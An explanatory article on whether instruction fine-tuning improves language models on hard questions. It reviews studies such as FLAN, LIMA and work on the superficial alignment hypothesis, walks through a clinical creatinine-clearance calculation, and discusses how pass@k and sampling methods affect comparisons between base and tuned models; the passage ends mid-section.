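# Does instruction fine-tuning help language models answer complex questions, and when does domain knowledge fail to transfer?

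## Base models, instruction tuning and the kinds of hard question

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the network again. Instruction tuning is a later round of training on requests paired with good answers. It is meant to turn a model that continues text into one that responds to what a user asks, and nearly every public chatbot has gone through some form of it. Researchers disagree about whether it also makes a model better at hard questions. They have also had trouble explaining why a model so often fails to use specialist facts it learned in further training when a new question depends on them.

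### From base model to assistant

Developers first pretrain a language model on trillions of tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing. They adjust the network's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability of the token that comes next in the text. The result is a base model. It may contain a lot of medical or legal knowledge, but *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introduction for researchers, describes base models as treating instructions as text to complete, not as commands to carry out. A base model given an exam question may therefore produce a second exam question instead of an answer.

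Instruction tuning keeps the next-token objective but trains on instructions paired with demonstration answers, raising the probability of the answers' tokens. It is a form of supervised fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the desired output. Continued pretraining also keeps the objective, but it uses raw text from one domain, such as medical articles. This exposes the model to more facts but not to examples of how to answer requests.

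Preference training uses people's choices between two answers to the same request. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second network to predict those choices, then adjust the language model so that this network scores its answers higher. Direct preference optimization adjusts the language model on the compared pairs without a second network.

When a question has a checkable answer, developers can train a model without relying on human preferences. In what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a question several times and a program checks the results. *MedCalc-R1* (2026), which applies the method to clinical calculations, draws five attempts per question and compares the reward for each with the average of the five. If the reward were 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,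 a single success among five attempts would count as +0.8 and each failure as −0.2, so training would make the successful attempt more likely. If all five attempts failed, each would count as 0 and the model would learn nothing from the question. This is why *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on the method, says that reinforcement learning cannot strengthen an attempt the model never makes. *MedCalc-R1* reduces the problem by giving partial credit for near misses.

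Real models mix these stages more than the simple sequence suggests. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a family of fully open models. The largest has 375 billion parameters (weights). It was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, then trained on about 1.9 trillion more of selected text, which already included instruction following. Reinforcement learning in five domains came next, and supervised fine-tuning on roughly 330 billion tokens came last. The family's pretraining data also includes instruction-style examples. A recent "base model" may therefore have been trained on many instructions, so a small performance gap between it and its assistant version need not mean that instruction data did little. It is also risky to credit a large gap entirely to instruction tuning, because the assistant version has usually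 had preference or reinforcement training too.

Fine-tuning methods also differ in how much of the network they change. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This takes far fewer computing resources but restricts the changes that training can make. Either method can be used with any of the kinds of training above, and a finding about one method may not hold for the other.

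### What the training loss measures

Write x for the instruction and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the n tokens of the demonstration answer. The instruction-tuning loss for that example is

L = −(1/n) × [log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

where p is the probability that the model gives to a token after the instruction and all the earlier tokens of the answer. In words, it is the average negative log-probability of the answer tokens, given the instruction. A token with probability 0.95 contributes about 0.05 to the sum, and one with probability 0.05 contributes about 3. In their survey, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, write the loss without the division by n, which gives long answers more weight.

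This loss depends on correctness only through the choice of demonstration, and it reflects the method used to find the answer only if the demonstration spells that method out. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, of which three digits settle the result and the rest are ordinary phrasing. If the model gives 0.95 to each of the 97 ordinary tokens and 0.05 to each of the three digits, the loss is 0.14 per token, equivalent to a typical token probability of 87 per cent. The model has learned to write something that looks very much like the answer, but its chance of sampling all three digits correctly is one in 8,000.

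Fitting demonstrated answers differs from finding answers in a second way. During training, the model predicts each token from the demonstration's correct earlier tokens, but in use it predicts each token from what it has already written, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Demonstrations without mistakes do not train a model to recover from them.

A model can also lower the loss in different ways. If a demonstration gives only a number, memorising that number for that instruction works as well as learning the calculation. A fully worked demonstration is better because it gives the model practice at each step, but if a step depends on a fact the model lacks, the example mostly teaches it to put some number there. Imitation may still teach a method. Yu and colleagues say that fitting long worked solutions pushes a model to learn the mechanics of problem-solving,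 though their survey also lists severe overfitting and limited generalisation among the known weaknesses of the standard technique. Because the loss is compatible with either outcome, the model must be tested on new questions to find out which one a given training run produced.

### Three ways for a question to be complex

A question can be complex because it takes more reasoning steps, depends on rarer knowledge, or is unlike the training data. One clinical question from *MedCalc-Bench*, a benchmark that Khandekar, Jin and colleagues (2024) built from 55 calculators that doctors use, can be hard in all three ways. *MedCalc-R1* reprints the question in full.

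The patient is a 59-year-old woman whom a hospital admitted in 2008 with kidney disease. She was 154.2 cm tall and weighed 44.0 kg, and her blood creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, was 4.2 mg/dL. The task is to estimate her creatinine clearance on admission with the Cockcroft-Gault equation, which for a woman is

(140 − age) × weight × 0.85 / (72 × creatinine)

Under the question's rule for weight, the model should use an adjusted weight for an overweight patient, the actual weight for an underweight patient, and the smaller of the actual and "ideal" weights for a patient of normal weight. The patient's body mass index is 44.0 / 1.542² = 18.5, just inside the normal range. The usual formula for a woman's ideal weight, 45.5 kg plus 2.3 kg for every inch of height above 60, gives 47.1 kg. Her actual weight of 44.0 kg is smaller, so the clearance is (81 × 44.0 × 0.85) /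 (72 × 4.2) = 10.02 mL/min. The benchmark accepts any answer within 5 per cent of this, from 9.52 to 10.52.

The model has to complete eight steps. It must select the right creatinine, compute the body mass index, classify it, compute the ideal weight, take the smaller weight, and then do two multiplications and a division. If it got each step right 95 per cent of the time, independently, it would reach the correct answer only about two times in three. The creatinine is easy to get wrong because the patient's note covers more than a decade and gives readings from 1.96 to 7.1. A model that used the 6.0 from September 2008 would answer 7.0 mL/min. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) lists values from the wrong visit among the main failures on this benchmark. A model can also get the arithmetic wrong after doing everything else correctly. Khandekar and colleagues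 show OpenAI's GPT-4 writing out the correct formula for LDL cholesterol and filling in the correct numbers, 215 − 10 − 385/5, but giving 142 instead of 128.

A question can also be hard in a different way, because it needs rarer knowledge. This one states the rule for choosing a weight but gives neither the equation nor the formula for ideal weight, and careful arithmetic cannot make up for a missing constant. A model that forgot the factor of 0.85 would answer 11.8, and one that always used the ideal weight would answer 10.7, both outside the accepted range. Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* that there is no consensus on which weight belongs in the equation, so models have no single convention to memorise. Krohn-Grimberghe objects to testing this sort of recall at all, since doctors look formulas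 up, and proposes putting the formula in the prompt. That would remove most of the need for rare knowledge but would not shorten the chain of steps.

The question could also differ from the training data, which researchers call distribution shift. Whether it does depends on what the model has seen. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues note that the benchmark is in English with US conventions, and that other units and date formats would create more ways to fail. A laboratory elsewhere might report the same creatinine as 371 µmol/L. Using that number in the equation without converting it gives a clearance of 0.11, although the patient and the medical knowledge needed are the same. Or suppose developers had tuned a model on thousands of these questions, which normally ask for values on first admission, and a doctor then asked about June 2019. The right inputs would be a creatinine of 7.0 and an age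 of about 70, and a model that had learned to use the admission values would get the answer wrong.

A single wrong answer can involve more than one kind of error. *MedCalc-R1* reproduces an answer to the question from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small assistant model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model correctly wrote that it should use the smaller of the ideal and actual weights. It then used an "ideal body weight of 60kg", a figure with no basis in the note or the usual formula, and arrived at 12.76. The invented weight looks like a gap in knowledge, but the model also failed to follow its own rule. If it had, it would have used the actual weight of 44kg and got the right answer. It also made an arithmetic error, since its own figures give 13.66. A grader who saw only that 12.76 was wrong could not tell which kind of training might have helped.

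### Prompts and written reasoning

The prompt also affects the answer. A zero-shot prompt contains the question and no worked examples, while a few-shot prompt puts several examples before the question. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Large Language Models*, cite learning a task from such examples as an ability that GPT-3, a base model from 2020, had and its smaller predecessor largely lacked. This learning doesn't change the model's weights. For a base model, the examples partly substitute for instruction tuning, because they make an answer the natural continuation of the prompt. Examples can also supply knowledge. When Khandekar and colleagues give a model one worked example, it comes from the same calculator as the test question, so it shows the model the formula as well as the layout.

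Chain of thought means reasoning steps that a model writes out before its answer. A prompt can ask for them, or developers can train the model on demonstrations that include them. The steps matter because each new token depends on all the text before it. Once a model has written "BMI 18.5, normal", it can use that result to choose the weight, whereas a model that must answer at once has to get from the patient's note to "10.0" without any written intermediate results. The written steps can be wrong even when the answer is correct. In the response that *MedCalc-R1* presents as its own model's success on this question, the body mass index is 18.7 instead of 18.5, an error that did no harm only because both values count as normal.

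To test whether instruction tuning improves answers to hard questions, researchers give a base model and its tuned version the same questions. They then have to separate more correct answers from better-presented ones, since on one view tuning teaches only presentation. It also helps to sample many answers to each question, because a single answer usually won't show whether a base model is correct once in fifty tries or never. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

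A model that has gained domain knowledge may still fail to use it on new questions. After training on medical articles, for example, a model might recite the ideal-weight formula on request but still put 60 kg into the equation. A wrong clearance could mean that the model never learned the formula or that it learned the formula but didn't use it, so a good test includes a question about the formula alone as well as one whose answer depends on it.

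## FLAN and LIMA: whether tuning adds ability or only a way of answering

### FLAN and unfamiliar tasks

In an early study of instruction tuning, *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) at Google tested whether tuning a model on some tasks would help it with others. They started with a base model of 137 billion parameters and 62 existing datasets, covering tasks such as translation and reading comprehension, and wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. They sorted the datasets into twelve clusters by type of task and, before testing the model on one cluster, tuned it only on the others. For instance, a model tested on judging whether one sentence followed from another had not been tuned on that task. They named the tuned model FLAN.

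FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had worked examples in the prompt. On ten, it beat GPT-3 even when only GPT-3 had examples. The gains came mostly on tasks that people would naturally phrase as instructions. FLAN beat its own base model on only three of the seven tasks that amounted to finishing a sentence or paragraph. A base model already continues text, so an instruction adds little there. One would expect this pattern if tuning mainly helped the model recognise which task it had been given.

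The benefit also depended on model size. When Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment on five models, tuning improved results on unseen tasks at 68 and 137 billion parameters but worsened them at 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion. They suggested that learning roughly 40 tasks may have used up the small models' capacity. They also tested whether the instructions mattered or practice on many tasks was enough. Models tuned on bare inputs and outputs, or on inputs with only the dataset's name attached, did substantially worse on unseen tasks than models tuned with instructions.

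FLAN's training answers were short, at most 256 tokens. In 2022 Chung and colleagues tuned Google's PaLM models on more than 1,800 tasks to make Flan-PaLM, and studied how the tuning affected reasoning. They found that tuning without worked reasoning made the models worse at questions that called for a chain of thought. Adding nine datasets of worked reasoning to the training data reversed the loss. A plausible explanation is that a model trained on bare answers learns to answer at once, even when it would do better to write out the steps.

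### LIMA's thousand examples

By 2023 some developers were tuning models on millions of examples. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000. They took 400 answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 articles from wikiHow, 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit and 50 tasks from an existing instruction dataset, and wrote the other 200 prompts and answers themselves. The requests varied widely, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant.

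LIMA tested what it called the superficial alignment hypothesis, where "alignment" means turning a base model into an assistant. The hypothesis holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches the model which of the formats it has seen to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

Crowd workers comparing answers to 300 prompts judged LIMA's at least as good as GPT-4's 43 per cent of the time, and at least as good as those of Google's Bard 58 per cent of the time. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a version of the same base model tuned on 52,000 examples. Using a smaller model, Zhou and colleagues increased the number of training examples up to 16-fold without improving the helpfulness scores that ChatGPT gave the answers. Adding 30 conversations to LIMA's training data raised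 the share of excellent replies in live chats from 45 to 76 per cent. The researchers reasoned that 30 examples could hardly have taught the model to converse, so it must have acquired most of that ability in pretraining.

LIMA also found that as tuning went on, the model gave lower probability to answers it had not trained on, which is normally a sign of overfitting, yet the quality of its own answers rose. The researchers therefore chose the final version by reading the model's output.

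LIMA's result is good evidence that a little data can produce an agreeable chatbot, but much weaker evidence about capabilities. The prompts were requests for things like parenting advice, recipes and comedy sketches, and the workers chose the answer they preferred without an answer key. We can learn little from those preferences about whether tuning could help a model complete an eight-step clinical calculation.

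### How little it takes to change the answers

Instruction tuning can raise a model's score on unseen tasks by teaching it which answers are allowed, without making it better at choosing the right one. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tuned a model of 770 million parameters, far below the size at which FLAN's gains appeared, and tested it on 119 unseen tasks. With one training example per task, its score on classification questions rose from 12.8 to 43 per cent. A program that picked at random from the labels each question allowed scored 42.6 per cent.

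The share of the model's answers that were among the allowed labels rose from 27 per cent before tuning to 97 per cent after. Dividing each score by that share gives a rough accuracy for answers in the right form of 47 per cent before tuning and 44 per cent after. Tuning had taught the model to answer with a label but had not made it better at choosing the right one. With 200 examples per task the score reached 52 per cent, so longer training improved more than the format of the answers.

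Kung and Peng also cut the task descriptions down to a list of allowed labels. LLaMA with 7 billion parameters scored 59.2 per cent on classification after training on the full descriptions and 56.6 per cent after training on the stripped ones. This small drop seems to clash with Wei and colleagues' finding that instructions matter, probably because Kung and Peng's stripped prompts still listed the possible answers and included an example, which give a model far more information about an unfamiliar task than a dataset's name does. Both scores are well above the 42.6 per cent for guessing. Kung and Peng tested no larger models, so their result may not hold at greater scale.

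In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on LIMA's answers without the instructions. A language model then compared its responses with those of a model tuned on the full instruction-answer pairs. Equal quality would have given a win rate of 50 per cent. The answers-only model won 43.3 per cent of the time against the fully tuned model, and the base model won 2.4 per cent.

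The base model seems to have already linked requests to suitable answers. Given a request, it assigned a higher probability to the right answer than to the answer to a different request 80 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the tuned model did. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that it failed in use because it gave even higher probability to text that wasn't an answer at all. Almost any training that shifted it away from such text helped. Tuning only on poems, or only on maths word problems, gave win rates of about 23 per cent on general requests, although tuning on chess games gave 2 per cent. Three handwritten rules reached 24.4 per cent without any training, by gradually raising the probability of stopping, penalising repetition and adjusting the probabilities of 15 words. These win rates are based on a judge's preferences, so they show how easily a base model starts to respond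 like an assistant but not whether its answers are correct.

Tuning a model to copy a better assistant does not seem to solve the problem. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues studied models tuned on data generated by powerful commercial systems. According to Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024), the models picked up the systems' style but not their knowledge.

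### LoRA, full fine-tuning and borrowed tokens

Ghosh and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, mainly on Llama 2 models. For each token in a tuned model's answer, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how highly it ranked that token. The LoRA-tuned model's token was usually the base model's top choice too. The differences were concentrated in the first 5 per cent of each sentence, in openers such as "However". Using 52 or even 326 times as much training data did not significantly change the quality of the answers, as scored by GPT-4.

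Full fine-tuning changed tokens throughout the answer, often for the worse. A LoRA model trained on 1,000 examples scored higher for factual accuracy than a fully tuned model trained on 326 times as many. When a user asked about the largest and shortest words in English, one fully tuned model took parts of its answer from training examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. Four expert evaluators traced 87 per cent of 1,000 false or unhelpful phrases from fully tuned models to training examples about similar concepts, but only 13.9 per cent of 500 phrases from LoRA models.

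The comparison may have put full fine-tuning at a disadvantage, though. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and Ghosh and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁵ for both methods. Zhou and colleagues started at a fifth of that rate for LIMA, and Hewitt and colleagues used a fifth of it for Llama-2-7B. The larger steps alone could have overwritten more of what the model learned in pretraining. Ghosh and colleagues also limit their conclusions to general-purpose instruction data, and say that data built to teach step-by-step maths may have different effects.

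Two models can agree on most tokens without being equally able. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a weak chess program that picks the same move as a strong one 95 per cent of the time. Working out which moves to change, and how, could still be very hard. The few digits that determine the result of a calculation could also be hard to get right. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the difference between base models and assistants is in stylistic tokens, but argues that reasoning may be less superficial than earlier findings implied.

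### Style saturates before reasoning does

If tuning taught only a way of answering, its benefits should run out once the model had picked up the style. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples and tested them on tasks with objective scores. These included GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and multi-hop questions, which require combining two or more facts. Scores kept rising roughly as a power law,

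P ∝ D^(1/b)

where P is the score, D is the number of examples and b is a constant for each model and task. If b were 4, for example, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.8. No such curve can continue for ever, since scores stop at 100 per cent, but the early plateau that Zhou and colleagues saw in helpfulness ratings did not appear.

To find out what was improving, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Improvements in formatting levelled off after 100 examples, but errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling with 1,000 examples and again with the full training set. They also found that total maths mistakes tracked reasoning errors (r² = 0.98) more closely than formatting errors (r² = 0.93), but that difference means little with only four levels of training to compare. The continued fall in reasoning errors is better evidence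 that tuning improved more than formatting.

They also tuned Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 GSM8K maths problems. The LIMA model solved 14.7 per cent of the GSM8K test problems, and the maths model solved 46.5 per cent. Some of that gap could come from learning GSM8K's answer format, although the error counts suggest that 100 examples would have been enough for that. Yet when GPT-4o judged the answers to these problems using LIMA's own prompt, it preferred the LIMA model's 84.4 per cent of the time and the maths model's 0.24 per cent of the time. Preference judgements that can favour the less accurate model so heavily are a poor test of whether tuning adds ability, and much of the evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis rests on judgements of this kind.

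Raghavendra and colleagues also questioned whether knowledge has to come from pretraining. They wrote pairs of questions about 100 news events that happened after Llama-3-8B's training data ended. One question in each pair asked for the fact itself, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. The other required a further step, such as naming that artist's father. They then used the new facts to train the base model and a version they had already tuned on multi-hop questions about older facts. On the questions with a further step, the base model reached 37 per cent and the tuned model 55 per cent.

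They conclude that tuning for reasoning helps a model absorb and use new knowledge. But before seeing the new facts, the tuned model already scored 27 per cent on these questions, and the base model 12 per cent. Learning the facts added 28 points to the tuned model's score and 25 to the base model's, a small difference for a test of 100 questions. The evidence is stronger for questions where the prompt supplied the fact, which added 22 points to the base model's score and 44 to the tuned model's, bringing the latter to 71 per cent. Tuning apparently taught the model to reason from a fact in the prompt, but it is much less clear that it taught the model to use one stored in its weights.

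Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, tried to teach form without correct content. They tuned a base model of about 1 billion parameters on eight short, neatly set-out additions with wrong sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, and then applied reinforcement learning on GSM8K. The model then solved 69.3 per cent of the test problems in at least one of two attempts, compared with 35.0 per cent after reinforcement learning alone and 60.7 per cent when reinforcement learning followed tuning on GSM8K's correct worked solutions.

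Eight wrong sums cannot have taught the model arithmetic, so the improvement over reinforcement learning alone probably came from the layout. The grading accepted only answers in an exact format, which would have penalised a model that had never learned it. Given 32 attempts per problem, the model without any tuning solved 80.1 per cent, and the other models' lead over it shrank to less than ten points. The lead over correct worked solutions is less certain. Eight examples with correct sums led to only 60.9 per cent, and since there is no obvious reason why wrong sums should teach more than right ones, differences of this size may be chance. Worked solutions also helped without reinforcement learning. The model scored 43.6 per cent after tuning on correct solutions alone, and 13.8 per cent on average when every solution contained an error.

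### Measuring the hypothesis in bits

The dispute is partly about definitions, because Zhou and colleagues did not define "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely enough to establish how much improvement from tuning would refute their claim. In February 2026, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues proposed a definition in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* that replaces both terms with the length of a computer program.

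They begin by defining a task as a set of inputs, a probability for each input and a rule for scoring outputs. In school maths the inputs are problems, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. A program's score on the task is its average over the inputs. The complexity of task T at a target score δ is then the length in bits of the shortest program P that reaches the target:

C(T at δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

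A program that solved 90 per cent of school maths problems from scratch would presumably be very long, because it would have to interpret English as well as calculate. If the program can use a pretrained model's weights, θ, and these don't count towards its length, we get a second quantity, C(T at δ | θ). This may be far smaller, since the program might need to do little more than load the model and add a prompt. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many tasks that are complex on their own have short, high-scoring programs once a pretrained model is available.

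No general method can find the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short ones and treated their lengths as upper bounds on the minimum. Some programs stored a prompt, some stored training examples and fine-tuned the model on them before answering, and others stored the weights of a LoRA addition. The researchers used the model itself to compress the prompts and examples, so text to which it assigns a high probability takes up little space. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Because all the lengths are measured in bits, a few-shot prompt, a thousand training examples and a LoRA addition can be compared directly.

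With a program of only 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, the 32-billion-parameter base model Olmo3 scored 72.2 per cent on GSM8K. Without a program, the base models in the study scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised Olmo3's score to 78.4 per cent, and much longer programs did not raise it substantially further.

This resolves much of the conflict with Raghavendra and colleagues. A model can reach a good score with very little added information and still need much more to reach its best, so continued improvement with more examples does not refute the hypothesis in its new form. Anyone who calls a particular case superficial has to specify the score and the number of bits allowed. Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no cut-off because they see no principled way to choose one.

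The definition does not settle whether tuning teaches only a way of answering, since a short program can still contain knowledge. The Cockcroft-Gault equation, for example, fits into about 40 characters, or some 300 bits, so a 4,358-bit program could hold it many times over. Adding a missing formula would count as a very small change on this measure, yet it could be all the knowledge the model lacked for a clinical question.

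Their results for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, also fit badly with the idea that later training only changes style. The best program they found for the pretrained version scored 58.4 per cent on GSM8K and took up about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model. The released assistant version reached 82.8 per cent, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to its score. Later training had therefore made a good score reachable with a much shorter program and raised the best score found in the study. However, that training included GSM8K's own training problems, so some of the gain may be specific to this test. A better program for the pretrained version may also exist.

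### Where fine-tuning changes the network

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base models of 1 to 32 billion parameters with versions that had received only supervised fine-tuning. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and the last ones affect the choice of the next token most directly. Given the same text, the two versions had nearly identical internal representations through most of the layers, but these diverged sharply near the end. In a separate training run on the 13-billion-parameter OLMo2, the weights in the final layer changed about twice as much as those in the early layers.

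They also swapped blocks of layers between base and tuned versions. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the swaps they report for the 13-billion-parameter model changed the score by only 0.001 to 0.003. Together, these findings seem to favour the view that tuning adjusts the output without changing the underlying knowledge.

Training only the last layers worked badly, however. Zhao and colleagues divided each model into five blocks and applied LoRA to some blocks and not others. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 13.5 per cent on GSM8K when they trained only the last block, compared with 19 per cent when they trained all five. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.5 per cent when they trained a single intermediate block, compared with 28 per cent when they trained all five. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also found that training only a model's output layer gave poor results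 on GSM8K. The layers that ordinary tuning changes most are therefore not necessarily the ones where training improves maths most.

The size of the advantage is doubtful. The best choice of blocks differed between models, and choosing it after seeing the scores exaggerates its lead. The scores are also surprisingly low. The 32-billion-parameter model reached 32 per cent at best, less than the 7-billion-parameter one. Misra and colleagues got 43.6 per cent from the 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 by tuning it on GSM8K's worked solutions, compared with Zhao and colleagues' 19 per cent. Misra and colleagues allowed two attempts per problem, but that alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

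## Base models against their tuned versions on mathematics and clinical calculation

Giving a tuned model and its base model the same questions is a more direct way to find out what tuning adds. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) did this with eight pairs of models in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models* and found that the base model often scored higher. But much of its lead probably comes from differences in how the researchers sampled and read the two models' answers.

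### Eight pairs of models

The pairs range in size from Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B (0.6 billion parameters) to Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 (a trillion). Munjal and colleagues tested them on GSM8K (1,319 school problems), Math-500 (500 harder problems from American school competitions) and the clinical calculations in MedCalc-Bench. Each model made 20 attempts at every question, and the question counted as solved if any attempt was correct. Each cell below gives the tuned model's percentage, then the base model's.

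| Pair | GSM8K, no examples | GSM8K, eight examples | Math-500 | MedCalc-Bench, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 84.8 / 86.5 | 85.8 / 83.3 | 78.0 / 75.0 | 30.4 / 42.7 |
| SmolLM-3B | 72.0 / 86.5 | 90.1 / 93.3 | 86.2 / 72.0 | 39.3 / 61.9 |
| Llama3-3B | 61.9 / 56.7 | 81.3 / 73.9 | 67.2 / 29.0 | 28.9 / 62.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.9 / 97.7 | 96.1 / 93.0 | 73.4 / 85.8 | 56.8 / 52.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.0 / 97.7 | 97.4 / 96.2 | 78.0 / 88.8 | 60.2 / 70.1 |
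| Llama3-70B | 58.2 / 90.8 | 91.5 / 95.4 | 59.8 / 52.6 | 44.9 / 51.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 69.9 / 96.6 | 95.8 / 97.1 | 95.2 / 89.8 | 65.8 / 63.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.6 / 98.9 | 95.8 / 97.9 | 94.2 / 93.8 | 70.1 / 76.2 |

With no worked examples in the prompt, the base model led on GSM8K in seven of the eight pairs, and by 27 to 33 points in the five largest. Adding eight examples removed most of the difference, and each version then led in four pairs. On MedCalc-Bench the base model led in six pairs, including Llama3-70B by 51.7 to 44.9 per cent, while the tuned versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-8B beat their base models. Tuning seemed to help small models most on Math-500, where the tuned Llama3-3B solved 67.2 per cent of the problems and its base model solved 29.0 per cent.

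Munjal and colleagues asked whether tuned models would still outperform base models if the base models used a stronger sampling method, which is a narrower question than whether tuning makes a model worse at reasoning. They conclude that tuned models depend on worked examples and that the gains from tuning do not reliably carry over to a new domain. They make no claim about which part of tuning causes the differences.

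### What pass@k measures

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p on each independent attempt. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

and pass@k is the average of this over all the questions. A model with a 10 per cent chance on every question scores 10 per cent at pass@1 and about 88 per cent at pass@20, because 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88. A model that always solves 30 per cent of the questions and never solves the rest scores 30 per cent on both. Someone who asks each question once would do three times as well with the consistent model, yet it loses badly at pass@20. A high pass@20 is useful in practice only if something can pick out the correct attempt. A programmer can run tests on 20 pieces of code, but a doctor with 20 different creatinine clearances has no answer key.

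To estimate pass@k, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, drew n attempts per question, counted the c correct ones and computed

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. This is the chance that a random choice of k attempts includes a correct one. They drew 200 attempts for values of k up to 100. Munjal and colleagues drew only the 20 they needed, so each question scores either 1 or 0 and a single lucky attempt counts in full.

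The OpenAI researchers also found that the best temperature depends on k. Temperature controls how varied the attempts are. The sampling program divides the model's raw score for each token by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities, so a lower temperature makes the most likely token more likely to be chosen. For one of their models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because extra attempts help little if they are all alike.

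Fine-tuning can make a model's attempts more alike. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) tuned the base version of Llama-3-8B on 12,000 competition problems, training it to give the answer without working. Between the first and fourth passes through the data, pass@1 rose from 4.4 to 7.4 per cent, but pass@16 fell from 30.0 to 22.9 and pass@256 from 65.2 to 44.5. They attribute the fall to overconfidence: the ordinary loss keeps raising the probability of each training answer even when the model already gives it, and the model becomes similarly sure of its answers to new problems, most of which are wrong. On a single question, pass@1 and pass@k must rise or fall together, but over a set of questions pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls if the model becomes nearly certain of a few right answers and rules out the right answers to many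 others.

Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the loss for each example to

−log [1 − (1 − p)^N]

where p is now the probability of the whole demonstrated answer. Once p rises well above 1/N, further training barely increases it, which leaves some probability for other answers. When they trained on worked solutions with N = 64, pass@64 was 64.3 per cent, compared with 60.9 under the ordinary loss, but pass@1 was 7.8 per cent instead of 9.9. Working also made the original problem much milder. Under the ordinary loss, pass@64 rose from 51.2 per cent after the first pass to 61.7 after the third and then slipped by less than a point.

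Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, saw a similar trade-off in models of 0.5 and 2 billion parameters. As they tuned the models on reworded maths problems, pass@1 kept improving while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early. A hundred attempts at the same problem increasingly followed a single line of reasoning. Averaging the weights of an early and a late version recovered almost all the lost pass@k and also improved pass@1. When Dang and colleagues tuned a 7-billion-parameter assistant on 114,000 varied worked solutions in maths, science and coding, its attempts still became less varied, but not enough to lower pass@k.

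A tuned model could therefore score lower at pass@20 even if its first answers are better. Munjal and colleagues report only pass@20, so their scores don't show whether a model reasons worse or repeats similar answers across attempts.

### Twenty different openings against twenty near-copies

The sampling methods made repetition much more likely for one group of models than for the other. For the base models, Munjal and colleagues used chain-of-thought decoding, a method from Wang and Zhou's *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting* (2024). It takes the k most likely first tokens of the answer, starts one attempt from each, and then always picks the most likely next token. In one of Wang and Zhou's examples, a customer buys 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60 per cent of that price. Google's PaLM-2 answered "$60.00" when it started with the most likely token, but when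 it started with the tenth most likely, it wrote "We can calculate", worked through the prices and reached the correct answer of $64.

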